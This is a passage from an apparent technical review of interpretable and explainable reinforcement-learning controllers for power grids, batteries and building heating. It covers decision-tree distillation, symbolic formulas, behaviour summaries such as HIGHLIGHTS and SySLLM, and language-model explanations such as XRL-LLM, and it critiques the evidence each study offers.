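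The toy battery has two charge sensors, but its existing controller reads only sensor A. If engineers remove sensor A and train again, the new controller reads sensor B and performs just as well, so sensor A appears to have no value in this test. Yet if sensor A sticks at 0 under the existing controller, the battery will never discharge again. A deletion test on the trained policy could detect this dependence.

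## Controllers that people can read directly

The tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled explained the network it copied poorly, but it controlled the simulated grid better than the network did. If a grid company replaced the network with the tree, the differences between them would no longer matter. Each test on the path to a leaf would be a real reason for the action, because those tests alone would determine it. The toy battery's formula is already a controller of this kind.

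A rule that people can read directly is a faithful explanation of the controller because it is what the controller runs. People may still misread it, and a rule they understand perfectly may be unsafe, such as the published one that opens power lines without checking the result.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines an explanation as a second model that copies most of a black box's behaviour. Users could discard the original if the copy were perfect, but a copy that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

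This argument applies most directly to distilled trees, and less to simulated comparisons of two actions, which don't try to copy the policy.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are structured and meaningful, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. In one of her examples, a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City from records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced.

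The manager can also see what a readable model leaves out. The toy battery's formula, for example, does not include feeder voltage, so the manager knows to check that separately.

Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She also considers a weaker rule that would only require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version of the ban, in which whoever deploys a black box must prove that no readable model has similar accuracy.

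Grid measurements are structured and meaningful, which favours her case. But her examples are prediction tasks, whereas a controller's mistakes also change the states it must act on next. The KIT building tree kept only about 5% of its teacher's gain, so the evidence has to come from readable models used for control.

### Weighted sums in emergency load shedding

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural controller to disconnect demand when voltage falls too low, then fitted an oblique decision tree to its decisions. Each node of an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of several readings with a threshold, whereas a node of an ordinary tree compares only one reading.

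Suppose a controller should shed load when 0.6·v₁ + 0.4·v₂ < 0.90, where v₁ and v₂ are two voltages as fractions of their normal level. An oblique tree can check this weighted sum in one test. If both voltages are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.80 and 1.00, a single threshold of 0.90 on v₁ is wrong in a sixth of cases. A tree that compares one voltage at a time with a threshold can follow the slanted boundary in small steps, but it needs 33 tests to bring the errors below 1%.

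The oblique test is shorter but harder to interpret, because a high reading can compensate for a low one. With v₂ at 1.00, the controller leaves all demand connected until v₁ falls below 0.83. An operator has to calculate the lowest voltage the rule tolerates at the first location separately for each value of v₂.

Rules can also mislead operators when they use readings that normally agree. If v₁ and v₂ come from neighbouring sensors and are almost always equal, 3·v₁ − 2·v₂ is almost always equal to v₁, and training may produce either expression. An operator who reads the longer one correctly could still wrongly conclude that a high v₂ is a reason to shed load. The longer expression is also fragile, because a v₂ sensor that reads 0.05 too low raises the result by 0.10 and may prevent shedding when the grid needs it.

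Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding*, worked on trees that classify grid states as secure or insecure. They found single-threshold trees too deep to understand, but they also describe oblique rules that put a weight on every reading as "impossible to understand". Their remedy is to choose the weights θ at each node by minimizing

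E(θ) = H(θ)/N + λ₁·Σ|θᵢ| + λ₂·Σθᵢ²,

where H measures how mixed the labels remain after the split and N is the number of training states at the node. The λ₁ penalty sets unimportant weights to zero. Used alone, it tends to keep only one of several linked readings, so the λ₂ penalty spreads the weight among them, which also discourages large opposing weights like 3 and −2.

Dai and colleagues' tree chooses splits by a different criterion, the information gain ratio, which favors splits that separate the labels and penalizes those that divide the data too finely. A related patent application, Wuhan University's *Deep reinforcement learning emergency control strategy extraction method for power system* (2022), describes a test on a standard 39-node grid model with a DQN as the teacher. The controller receives readings from several past moments. If it used 39 voltages at ten moments, a tree with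 only ten oblique tests could contain 3,900 weights. The number of leaves would not show this. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* likewise warns that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may contain more information than an ordinary one.

Dai and colleagues report that their tree outperformed the neural controller, a single-threshold tree and an earlier kind of weighted oblique tree. They suggest using it either to show dispatchers how the network decides or to replace the network in field devices with little computing power. The tree is a readable controller only in the second use, because in the first the network stays in control and the tree is a post-hoc explanation that doesn't fully match it.

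The patent application proposes choosing among trees by fidelity, control performance and complexity. None of these criteria measures whether a dispatcher understands the rule. The tree's training data also comes from a specific fault scenario, so good results there are weak evidence of how the tree would perform under other faults.

### A formula in place of a network

At Delft University of Technology, Gao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, replaced the neural network inside a DQN with a symbolic network. Its units perform recognizable operations, such as squaring a number, multiplying two numbers or taking a sine. Each layer calculates

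g = W·h, then h′ = f(g),

where h is the layer's input, W its weights and f its list of operations. Training adjusts the weights in the same way as in a neural network, and the weights that remain at the end spell out a formula.

Two layers are enough for the toy battery. In the first layer, one unit multiplies x1 by x2, another passes on x3 and a third supplies the constant 1. In the second, one unit multiplies x1·x2 by the weighted sum 10·1 − 6·x3, giving x1·x2·(10 − 6·x3). All the other weights are zero.

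Training won't find such a short formula unless something removes the unnecessary weights, so Gao and colleagues penalize the square root of each weight's size. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.1, while reducing one from 1.01 to 1 lowers it by only 0.005. Training therefore tends to remove small weights and keep large ones.

Their controller receives the hour, the electricity price, the net demand and the battery's charge, and chooses among nine power levels from −120 to +120 kW. The network has 18 operations in each of three layers. With four inputs and nine outputs, it has 962 weights before training removes any, compared with about 34,000 in their neural DQN. A formula with several hundred weights and sines nested inside exponentials would be no easier to read than a neural network. Gao and colleagues focus on performance and report neither how many weights remained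 nor any of the learned formulas, so the study doesn't show that its controller is readable.

Even a short formula would give only Q-values, so a manager would have to compare those of all nine power levels to find out why the battery discharged at 60 kW.

The team tested both controllers on 14 days with a simulated 400 kWh battery and averaged the results over five training runs. They compared both with an optimizer that knows the day's demand and solar output in advance. The symbolic controller's daily costs averaged 27.98% above the optimizer's, compared with 25.44% for the neural DQN, which was cheaper on nine of the 14 days. In total, the symbolic controller cost $34,599 and the DQN $34,281, a difference of 0.9%. The team didn't test a conventional controller that works without advance knowledge, so the results don't establish whether either controller improves on ordinary practice.

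### A heating and cooling tree that software can check

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, built a decision tree that chooses thermostat settings every 15 minutes. Its inputs are the room temperature, the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, sunshine and the number of people present. Its training examples come from a planner that uses a learned model of the building:

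1. A neural network learns from historical data to predict the next room temperature, given the present conditions and the thermostat setting.
2. For one set of conditions, the planner draws 1,000 random sequences of 20 settings and predicts the result of each. It picks the first setting of the sequence with the best score for energy and comfort.
3. The planner repeats this many times, and the software records the setting it picks most often.
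4. The software does the same for many other conditions, then fits a tree to the recorded settings with CART, with no limit on depth.

The third step is necessary because the random draws make the planner erratic. In one test with identical weather, it had a more than 10% chance each of choosing 22°C and 15°C. Covering even a coarse grid of all possible conditions would have taken about 444 hours, so An and colleagues sampled historical conditions and added small random variations.

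They then verify the tree. Combining the tests on the path to a leaf gives a range for each input, such as a room temperature below 19°C and an outdoor temperature between −5 and 0°C. The software finds the leaves that apply when a room is outside its comfort range, which is 20 to 23.5°C in winter. It checks that the setting is above the room temperature if the room is too cold, and below it if the room is too warm. When a leaf fails this check, the software changes its setting to the middle of the comfort range, which is always on the correct side of the room temperature.

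The printed procedure examines only leaves whose conditions lie entirely outside the comfort range. A leaf that covers 19 to 21°C also handles cold rooms, so a complete check would have to include it.

When a room is already comfortable, the right setting depends on what happens next, so the software samples likely conditions and uses the neural model to estimate how often the room will still be comfortable one step later.

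An and colleagues tested the trees on a simulated five-zone building of 463 square metres, using January weather from two cities. They compared the trees with the building's default rules and with CLUE, an earlier controller that also plans with a learned model.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves corrected | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated chance of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |
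| Monthly saving over default rules, tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Monthly saving over default rules, CLUE | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |

The 88 faulty leaves in the Tucson decision tree could have left cold rooms unheated. The controller was fully readable, but a person reading it would probably have missed some of them among the more than 1,500 other leaves. The tree's form helped mainly because software could check every leaf and repair the faulty ones without retraining.

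The comfort estimates are weaker evidence because they depend on the same neural model that produced the tree's decisions, so an error in that model could affect both. An and colleagues also argue that checking one step ahead is equivalent to checking any number of steps. That is true if no state fails, but with a 5.4% failure rate per step, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of steps. If failures were independent, a room in Pittsburgh would have an 11% chance of staying comfortable for a whole ten-hour day. Failures probably cluster in the same weather, which would make the true chance higher.

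The guarantee for cold rooms is also limited, because it ensures that the thermostat signals for heat but not that the heating system is powerful enough to provide it. A test in January also provides little evidence about cooling.

An and colleagues report that their decision trees save 68.4% more energy than CLUE. This figure compares the two methods' energy savings, not their consumption. It is the average of about 15% in Pittsburgh and 121% in Tucson. When the savings from both cities are added together, the trees saved 37% more than CLUE. Part of the advantage may come from always using the planner's most frequent choice. Testing a planner that did the same without a tree would show how much.

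### When a tree becomes too large to read

None of these studies measured how large a tree can get before people stop understanding it. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, but how that applies to a tree depends on what the reader wants to know.

To understand one decision, a reader only has to follow one path through the tree. The Tucson tree has 1,646 leaves, so at least one path must contain 11 or more tests. But several tests on a path may concern the same input, and these can be combined: "below 22, below 20, below 19" reduces to "below 19". With six inputs, every path reduces to at most six ranges, however deep the tree is. For a grid controller with 354 readings, that limit rises to 354. The 100-leaf tree from Latvia is 18 tests deep, and each test on its longest path could involve a different part of the grid.

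To understand the whole policy, the reader needs to look at every leaf. Reading the Tucson tree would take more than 27 hours at one minute per leaf, and the reader would forget the first leaves before finishing. An engineer can review a tree of that size with software, but a building manager will not learn from it how the controller generally behaves.

The trees may be much larger than necessary. In both cities, adding training examples beyond about 100 made the trees larger but didn't improve control. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so one with at most about 100 leaves controlled the Tucson building about as well as the one with 1,646. The smaller tree would still need its own verification.

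Rudin criticizes CART for this tendency, saying that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. She recommends searching for the tree that minimizes

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ·(number of leaves).

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best tree is computationally hard. For a controller, the formula would also have to weight dangerous mistakes more heavily than harmless ones.

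### Performance and scale

The performance of the three controllers mostly supports Rudin. The load-shedding tree reportedly did better than its neural teacher, the heating trees saved more energy than a planner with a neural model, and the symbolic controller cost only 0.9% more than a DQN. But nobody knows whether the symbolic controller's formula is readable. If it is, Rudin's original rule might still allow the DQN, because the DQN performs slightly better, while the stricter version would probably rule it out.

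All three designs relied on neural networks or neural training methods. This is consistent with Rudin's position, since she accepts black boxes as tools during development. However, a readable controller does not always need a neural teacher. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains a single-threshold tree directly within PPO.

The objection about scale is harder to answer because these examples are small. The heating tree has six inputs, the battery controller has four, and the load-shedding test grid has 39 nodes. *SkillTree* reports that decision trees often perform poorly on long control tasks with many inputs and continuous actions, so it has the tree choose from a limited set of learned skills instead. On a grid, a skill might be "relieve the northern lines", and the operator could read why the controller chose it but not necessarily how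 the skill selects each switch.

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers little evidence on readable controllers for larger grids. *Emergency-Aware and Frequency-Constrained HVDC Planning for A Multi-Area Asynchronously Interconnected Grid* (2026) uses weighted oblique trees for a system of several linked areas. The trees convert limits on how far frequency may dip after a fault into linear rules for planning software, so they mark out safe conditions and don't choose control actions. The top-five entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues shows that good performance on a large simulated grid doesn't require a neural network, but it chooses actions by simulating many of them, so a person can't predict its choices from the rules alone.

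Dmitruka and Freivalds say their 14-substation results don't prove that the method scales to large networks, and they call their tree a candidate controller, not a safety-certified one. For real use, they would add filters that block certain actions, checks for further outages, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions. Each of these could override the tree, so an operator would again have to find out which part of the system made the decision.

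## Summaries of how a controller behaves overall

An operator who can't review every decision, as in emergency load shedding, has to decide in advance whether to rely on the controller. That requires knowing how it generally behaves and when it performs badly. A policy summary is meant to convey this through a short description of the controller's behaviour or a few selected examples of it.

In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) contrast summaries of an agent's overall behavior with explanations of single decisions, which are given after the decision is made. They expect summaries to help people choose between systems, work with one, or decide how much autonomy to give it.

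A distilled decision tree is also a global explanation, but it shows what the tree would do, while a summary can show what the controller did. Recorded actions reflect every part of the decision process. For example, LIME missed the fixed rule that sometimes kept the Indian microgrid's battery idle, but a record of the battery's behaviour would include those idle hours.

A record of behaviour doesn't show which measurements led to it. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) therefore combines summaries with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced each decision.

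### Choosing, describing and presenting situations

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne divide the work into three parts. The first is to choose k situations and record the controller's action in each:

T = {(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (s_k, a_k)}.

Limiting the summary to k situations keeps it short enough to read. The selection method can favour situations that occur often, that differ from one another, or in which a mistake would have serious consequences. To help someone choose between two controllers, it can favour situations where the two act differently.

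Another approach is to pick examples from which a person could work out the rest of the policy. Which examples work depends on how the person reasons. Suppose a summary of the toy battery shows that it discharges at 10 kW in state (1,1,0) and does nothing in (1,0,0), when the price is low. A reader who goes by the most similar example will predict 10 kW in (1,1,1), which differs from (1,1,0) in only one input. A reader who assumes the battery is run to earn money may guess that it discharges less to save some energy for the next expensive hour, which is closer to the true 4 kW. Amir and colleagues found in preliminary work that readers often reconstruct the policy inaccurately when they don't reason the way the method for choosing examples assumes.

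The second part is to describe each situation in terms people use. A grid controller may receive 354 readings, whereas an operator might think of "evening peak, northern lines heavily loaded, one transformer out for maintenance". Grouping states this way can hide differences that affect the controller's decisions, as the two-test tree did for the toy battery.

The third part is the interface. Video suits a robot, while plots or text may suit a controller with no visible body. Amir and colleagues also want users to be able to ask for situations the summary left out, since no automatic selection will cover everything users care about.

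### How HIGHLIGHTS selects its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm for the first part. It runs the controller in a simulator and gives each state an importance score,

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a),

where the maximum and minimum are over all actions a. VIPER weights its training examples for decision trees in almost the same way.

HIGHLIGHTS keeps the states with the highest importance scores so far. In the main experiments, it ran 50 simulations and kept five clips, each 40 steps long and ending ten steps after the important state. The five highest scores may all come from nearly identical situations, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

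Amir and Amir tested the summaries on 40 people, using three automated Pac-Man players with different amounts of training. Participants watched summaries of two players and chose one to play for them, earning ten cents whenever they picked the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best player with the worst, perhaps because the best player took more risks early.

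A second experiment, with 48 people, tested the diversity variant. When the two players were most alike, it raised the odds of a correct choice to about four times those with the basic version.

Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

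### A blackout with an importance of 2

Suppose a grid controller's reward subtracts 100 for a blackout, and the controller meets two states with three possible actions in each.

| State | Q-values | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily loaded line, still manageable | 12, 9, 4 | 8 |
| Blackout almost certain | −100, −101, −102 | 2 |

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by how much the choice of action matters there, so if the summary has room for only one of the two states, it keeps the first. In the second state the choice hardly matters, but an operator most needs to know that the controller can end up there.

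Sometimes the warning comes from an earlier state. If the controller assigned a value of 9 to one available action and −100 to another, that state has an importance of 109 and goes to the top of the summary. This works only if the controller's values reflected the danger. If it wrongly assigned 10 to the fatal switching action and 9 to the safe alternative, the importance is 1, and the summary omits both the mistake and its result. After a storm, there may have been no better action to show.

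The diversity variant doesn't solve this. Once the summary is full, the near-certain blackout can enter only by replacing the state most similar to it, and only if that state scores below 2. Clips can also be too short. On a grid with five-minute steps, a ten-step clip lasts 50 minutes, so a clip of a bad switching action would end before a blackout two hours later.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poorly trained agent may not recognize the states that people consider important, and they suggest combining the judgments of several agents. They also warn that the score may not make sense when there are many actions. For example, in every state, at least one of the 36-substation controller's 153 actions might cause an overload. Nearly every state would then score high because of an action the controller would never take.

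There are other selection rules. Saulières counts eight works that summarize a policy by its "critical states", but the definition of a critical state varies among them. An operator given such a summary therefore needs to know which definition it uses.

### Summaries written by a language model

Clips leave the viewer to work out the general pattern. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model describe it in words instead:

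1. Run the trained agent for 50 episodes.
2. At each step, use a rule-based program to write down what the agent can see and what it does, and record the reward so far.
3. Give the language model this record, a description of the task and instructions to summarize the agent's behaviour.
4. Generate ten summaries and convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Choose the one whose distance from the average ranks fifth, since summaries near the average tend to be general and those further away more specific.

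The agents in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) moved through small grids of squares, finding keys and opening doors. The most capable agent in the main task needed about 20 steps per episode, so its 50 episodes came to roughly 1,000 steps. A single four-week episode on the simulated power grid has 8,064 steps. The method handles longer records by splitting them up, summarizing each part and then summarizing the summaries. On a power grid, the first round of summaries could easily omit an emergency that lasted two steps.

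The language model's summary also depends on the program that describes each step. If the program leaves out voltages, the summary can't show that the controller neglects them.

To check accuracy, the team asked six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch two-minute videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The students then judged the points in the generated summaries that they had not made themselves. Each point scored 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On average, precision, which measures how far the students supported the generated points, was 0.839, and recall, which measures how many of the students' points the generated summaries included, was 0.840. The 2025 averages were 0.819 and 0.814. They rose because the team added two agents that play Crafter, a survival game; the scores for the original six agents did not change.

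These scores measure agreement with people who watched the agent, not faithfulness to its policy. All the students who judged one agent rejected the claim in its generated summary that it frequently checks for walls. One of the Crafter agents chose every action at random. Its summary listed "Predictable Behavior" and attributed the agent's failures partly to a lack of learning from past ones, yet the summary had the highest average precision of all, 0.929. A description can therefore match what observers see while giving a false account of how the agent chooses. A rare failure that appears in neither the video nor the generated summary does not change either score.

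### Preferred, but no better at identifying the agent

Admoni and colleagues compared written summaries of an agent's behaviour with highlight clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192. Each participant watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a written summary and a set of clips. Participants rated the written summary higher on all eight measures, including clarity and completeness, and 75.5% preferred it.

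In a second task, participants saw one type of summary and had to pick the agent it described from three 20-second videos. They did better than chance with both types, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the types for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the written summary were significantly more confident than those who watched the clips, but not significantly more accurate. The preference for text is therefore not evidence that people understood the agent better, though the study doesn't prove that the two formats work equally well.

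Participants' comments suggest that some preferred the text because it explained the agent's actions, including its unexpected turns at corners. But the language model had only a record of the agent's behaviour, so any reason it gave was a guess. An operator could easily mistake such a guess for information from inside the controller.

### Household batteries and grids

The clearest early example from energy is a controller for a household battery. Kumar, Mammen and Ramamritham (2019), in *Explainable AI Reinforcement Learning Agents for Residential Cost Savings*, trained a DQN variant on one month of consumption data from an apartment in India and tested it on the next month's data. The controller received electricity prices for the day ahead, the battery's charge and the current demand. It could charge the battery, discharge it or leave it idle.

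The team varied the battery's capacity from 5 to 30 kWh and described the controller's strategies from charts. With a small battery, the controller charged when electricity was cheap, discharged when it was expensive and otherwise did nothing. With a large one, it charged fully overnight and discharged continuously once the price rose. The controller reduced the electricity bill by 6–8%.

Those descriptions are easy to understand but leave out details a household would need. Electricity cost 4.25 rupees per kWh overnight, 5 rupees from 6 a.m. and 6 rupees from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. Each kWh stored overnight therefore saves 0.75 rupees if the household uses it at breakfast and 1.75 rupees in the evening. Discharging from 6 a.m. is good only if enough charge remains for the evening, and the summary doesn't show how often that happened. In an earlier test with a 0.9 kWh battery, the partly trained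 controller charged and discharged at random when this didn't affect the bill. Doing so could still wear out a real battery, but the study didn't account for battery life.

Kumar and colleagues also found that controllers trained with small batteries performed badly with large ones, while those trained with large batteries performed adequately with small ones. They attribute this to states of charge that a small battery never reaches. This may be the most useful part of the summary for a household planning to expand its battery, because it gives a condition under which the controller should not be trusted.

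For transmission grids, the closest tool to a behaviour summary is Grid2Viz, a web application for examining controllers that have run on Grid2Op. It has separate views for the scenario, an overview of the controller and a detailed study of its actions. These provide much of the interface that Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne describe. A ten-minute video uses Grid2Viz to analyse the best competition controllers, but it covers only one scenario, chosen for its tension, so it can't show how a controller usually behaves.

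No one appears to have tested these summaries with their intended users. Kumar and colleagues didn't show their descriptions to any households, and the people who judged HIGHLIGHTS and SySLLM were online participants watching games.

### What a grid summary would have to cover

No study has established what a summary for grid operators should contain, so the following requirements are inferences from the weaknesses of these methods and the results of grid and building studies.

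One of the rule-based controllers that de Jong and colleagues copied completed almost every day on the intact grid. With one transmission-side line out of service, it completed more than 96% of days. With one distribution-side line out, it failed on almost every day unless that line was one of three particular lines. A summary should report results for each outage separately, because results from the intact grid alone would have made this controller look nearly perfect.

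The KIT building data cover only one summer, and Germany averages 262 hours of sunshine in August but 42 in December (Butt et al.). A summary of that controller would therefore not show a manager what to expect in winter. Summaries also need to report different levels of demand separately, because a controller may cope with an outage at night but not during the evening peak.

The summary should include failed runs regardless of how important the controller rates them. For each one, engineers could work backwards in the simulator to find the last moment when another action would have kept the grid running. This would reveal the fatal switch that the controller had wrongly valued at 10. If there was no such moment, the summary should say so, so the operator knows that the controller needed help earlier or could not have prevented the blackout.

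**Frequency.** Each example needs a count of how often similar situations occurred and how they ended. Without it, an operator can't tell whether five clips represent five bad days in a year or five in a week. Fifty runs, the number used for both the Pac-Man clips and the written summaries, would also be too few to reliably reveal rare failures. If a controller fails in 1% of runs, there is a 61% chance that 50 runs will contain no failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 299 runs.

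On the 14-substation grid, four seasons, three load levels and 21 grid conditions (intact, or with one of 20 lines out) make 252 combinations. Five clips for each would total 1,260, far more than anyone would watch. A table of failure rates by combination, with clips available for the worst ones, would be more practical.

After reading the summary, operators could take a test similar to one that Amir and colleagues propose, in which people predict an agent's behaviour in situations they have not seen. For each new scenario, operators would say whether they would leave the controller in charge and how confident they were, and a simulation would show whether they were right. The results would indicate whether the summary produces calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on the controller when it is reliable and override it when it isn't.

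## Explanations written by language models

A summary of a controller's behaviour helps an operator before the controller takes over. When a particular action looks odd, the operator may get only a list of attribution scores, which takes some training to read. A language model can turn those scores into a paragraph of plain English. SySLLM used a language model to summarise recordings of whole episodes, but the texts in this section explain one action at a time.

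The main example from grid control is *XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026), which explains the decisions of a learned voltage controller.

### From three scores to a paragraph

The controller is a PPO policy for a standard test feeder with 33 buses, the points where lines and customers connect. Its 37 inputs are the voltage at each bus and the settings of four devices. It can switch either of two capacitor banks on or off, move either of two tap changers up or down one step, or do nothing. In 50 test episodes, it reduced the number of buses outside their voltage limits by 90.5% on average.

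The explanation takes three steps:

1. KernelSHAP scores the 37 inputs, and the software keeps the three with the largest absolute scores.
2. The software writes a prompt containing all the voltages, the chosen action in words, the three inputs with their scores, and some facts about the grid. These facts cover the voltage limits, what each device does and how the buses connect.
3. A language model writes a text that describes the situation, justifies the action, predicts its effect and names buses to keep watching.

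The first step is unreliable. KernelSHAP fits 37 scores to only 80 samples per decision, and the preprint doesn't report how often the top three inputs change between runs. Ranking by absolute score also mixes inputs that favoured the action with inputs that counted against it. The preprint describes any large absolute score as a push towards the chosen action, which is wrong when the score is negative.

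Jadhav and colleagues compared the texts in 30 scenarios with two simpler formats, the raw list of scores and fixed sentences filled in with the same three inputs. A language model rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

| | Raw SHAP scores | Fixed sentences | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Actionability | 1.64 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
| Completeness | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.17 |
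| Conciseness | 3.15 | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| **Overall** | **2.46** | **3.09** | **4.13** |

No operators took part in the study. The preprint also describes its system inconsistently. Its abstract adds "shunt regulators" to the capacitors and tap changers, while its results describe three devices instead of four, including a substation tap changer missing from the list of actions. It names GPT-4o-mini as the model that generates the explanations in one place and calls GPT-4 "our default" in another. The printed reward formula contains only penalties, so the reward can't rise above zero, yet the reported training reward reaches +17.3.

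A peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Energies* in 2026. Its abstract drops the shunt regulators and keeps the same headline scores.

### What the marks reward

The largest gain was in actionability. To score well on it, an explanation had to connect the problem to its solution through a chain of causes, and the language model was instructed to provide one. A list of scores or a fixed sentence can't do this, so the comparison inherently favored the language model.

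Accuracy meant describing the grid, the action and the physics correctly. None of the four scores measured whether the policy had chosen the action for the reason given.

In 15 scenarios at critical load, the explanations scored 2.80 when the prompt contained no grid facts and 4.23 when it contained all of them. When each type of fact was added alone, facts about the devices helped most, raising the score to 3.40. But all these facts describe the feeder, so the score rose without the prompt containing any more information about how the controller had decided.

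The scores also depended only weakly on the quality of the attribution. When the team replaced SHAP with simple gradients, the share of attributions that passed its faithfulness check fell from 0.65 to 0.46, but the score for the texts fell only from 4.08 to 3.72, still well above the 3.09 for fixed sentences built on SHAP. A reader who chose between these two by score would pick the better-written text, even though it was based on the less faithful attribution.

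Someone also has to check the facts about the grid. Jadhav and colleagues illustrate the value of these explanations with one that attributes a low voltage at bus 17 to a heavily loaded downstream branch and proposes switching on the capacitor at bus 24. On the standard map of this feeder, bus 17 is the last bus on the main line, so it has no downstream branch. Bus 24 is at the end of a separate branch that leaves the main line near the substation, and a capacitor there would do little for bus 17. If the prompt contains a mistake like this, the language model can repeat it in every explanation.

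Scores were fairly steady across repeated runs. The team generated five texts per scenario at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. The scores for one scenario had a standard deviation of 0.08 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.28 at 1.0. However, two texts can give different reasons for the same action and both score 4, so an operator might not get the same explanation twice even when the scores are steady.

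### Language models as judges

The preprint reports using GPT-4o-mini as both writer and judge. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for text from the judge's own model family among the known biases of language-model judges. Jadhav and colleagues hid which method had produced each text, but a judge can still favour a familiar style.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human experts as judges of explanations. As in the voltage study, several language models explained PPO agents from attribution scores, but these agents worked on two toy problems, balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. The experts marked 198 of the explanations for the landing problem as sound, partly sound or unsound. A panel of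 three language models then marked the same explanations by majority vote.

The panel agreed with the experts on 76.3% of the texts. A judge that called every text sound would have agreed on 74.7%, because the experts rated 148 of the 198 as sound. The panel recognized only 66% of the unsound texts and one of the 12 partly sound ones, and it rated more than 18% of the unsound texts as fully sound. Belouadah and colleagues found that a few correct statements in fluent prose often led the judges to overlook vague or missing reasoning.

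The panel did better when the team planted more errors, catching 76 of 95 unsound texts. Judges from the same model family as a text's writer were also less likely to misread the text's wording. Using related models may therefore prevent some mistakes while introducing the bias that Lukassen and colleagues describe, and only human marking would show which effect is larger.

On the landing task, with ordinary prompting, between 27% and 42% of the explanations from large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o were unsound. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave no unsound explanations in the 15 states tested. These models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer errors about physics. But a more capable model is also better at inventing a sound explanation that may not match how the controller made its decision.

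### What the power-flow check can confirm

Jadhav and colleagues also tested the attributions themselves with a method that avoids impossible grid states. If the voltage at a bus ranks first, the software changes the load at that bus to bring its voltage closer to normal. It then solves the power flow for the whole feeder and gives the new state to the policy. The attribution counts as faithful if the policy chooses a different action.

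Across the top three inputs, the action changed in 66% of tests, from 52% at light load to 81% at critical load. The top input alone changed the action in 86% of tests at critical load. A separate comparison of attribution methods lists SHAP at 74% at critical load, not 81%, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference.

Changing one load changes the voltage at many buses, though. Suppose a feeder with identical line sections has three buses in a row, at 0.97, 0.94 and 0.93 of normal voltage, and the policy switches on a capacitor whenever bus 2 is below 0.95. Reducing the load at bus 3 enough to raise its voltage by 0.03 also raises bus 1 by 0.01 and bus 2 by 0.02. Bus 2 is then at 0.96, so the policy leaves the capacitor off. An explanation that named bus 3's voltage would pass the check, although the policy never uses that voltage.

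The team could test how serious this is by changing the load at randomly chosen buses by similar amounts and counting how often the action changes. If it changed in 75% of critical cases, a result of 81% for SHAP's choices would mean very little. The preprint reports no such test. It does compare SHAP with LIME and gradients, whose top inputs changed the action in 53% and 46% of tests overall. SHAP's ranking therefore probably contains some information, but how much is unknown without the random baseline.

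The *Energies* abstract presents the rise with load as the most important finding, because it suggests that attributions are most reliable when the stakes are highest. A simpler explanation is that voltages start further below normal at critical load, so bringing one back towards normal takes a larger change in load. Larger changes are more likely to alter the action, whichever bus the engineer picks. The samples are also small, with only seven or eight scenarios at each of the four load levels if the 30 scenarios were divided evenly.

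The check can also reject a correct attribution. SHAP explains how strongly the policy favoured the chosen action. If a voltage reading raised that action's probability from 60% to 90%, correcting the voltage might return the probability to 60%, and the policy would still pick the same action. Some of the top inputs may also be device settings, such as a tap position, which have no matching load to change.

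Even a perfect version of this check would validate only the three inputs in the prompt and leave the sentences the language model writes from them untested.

### A sound reason the controller never used

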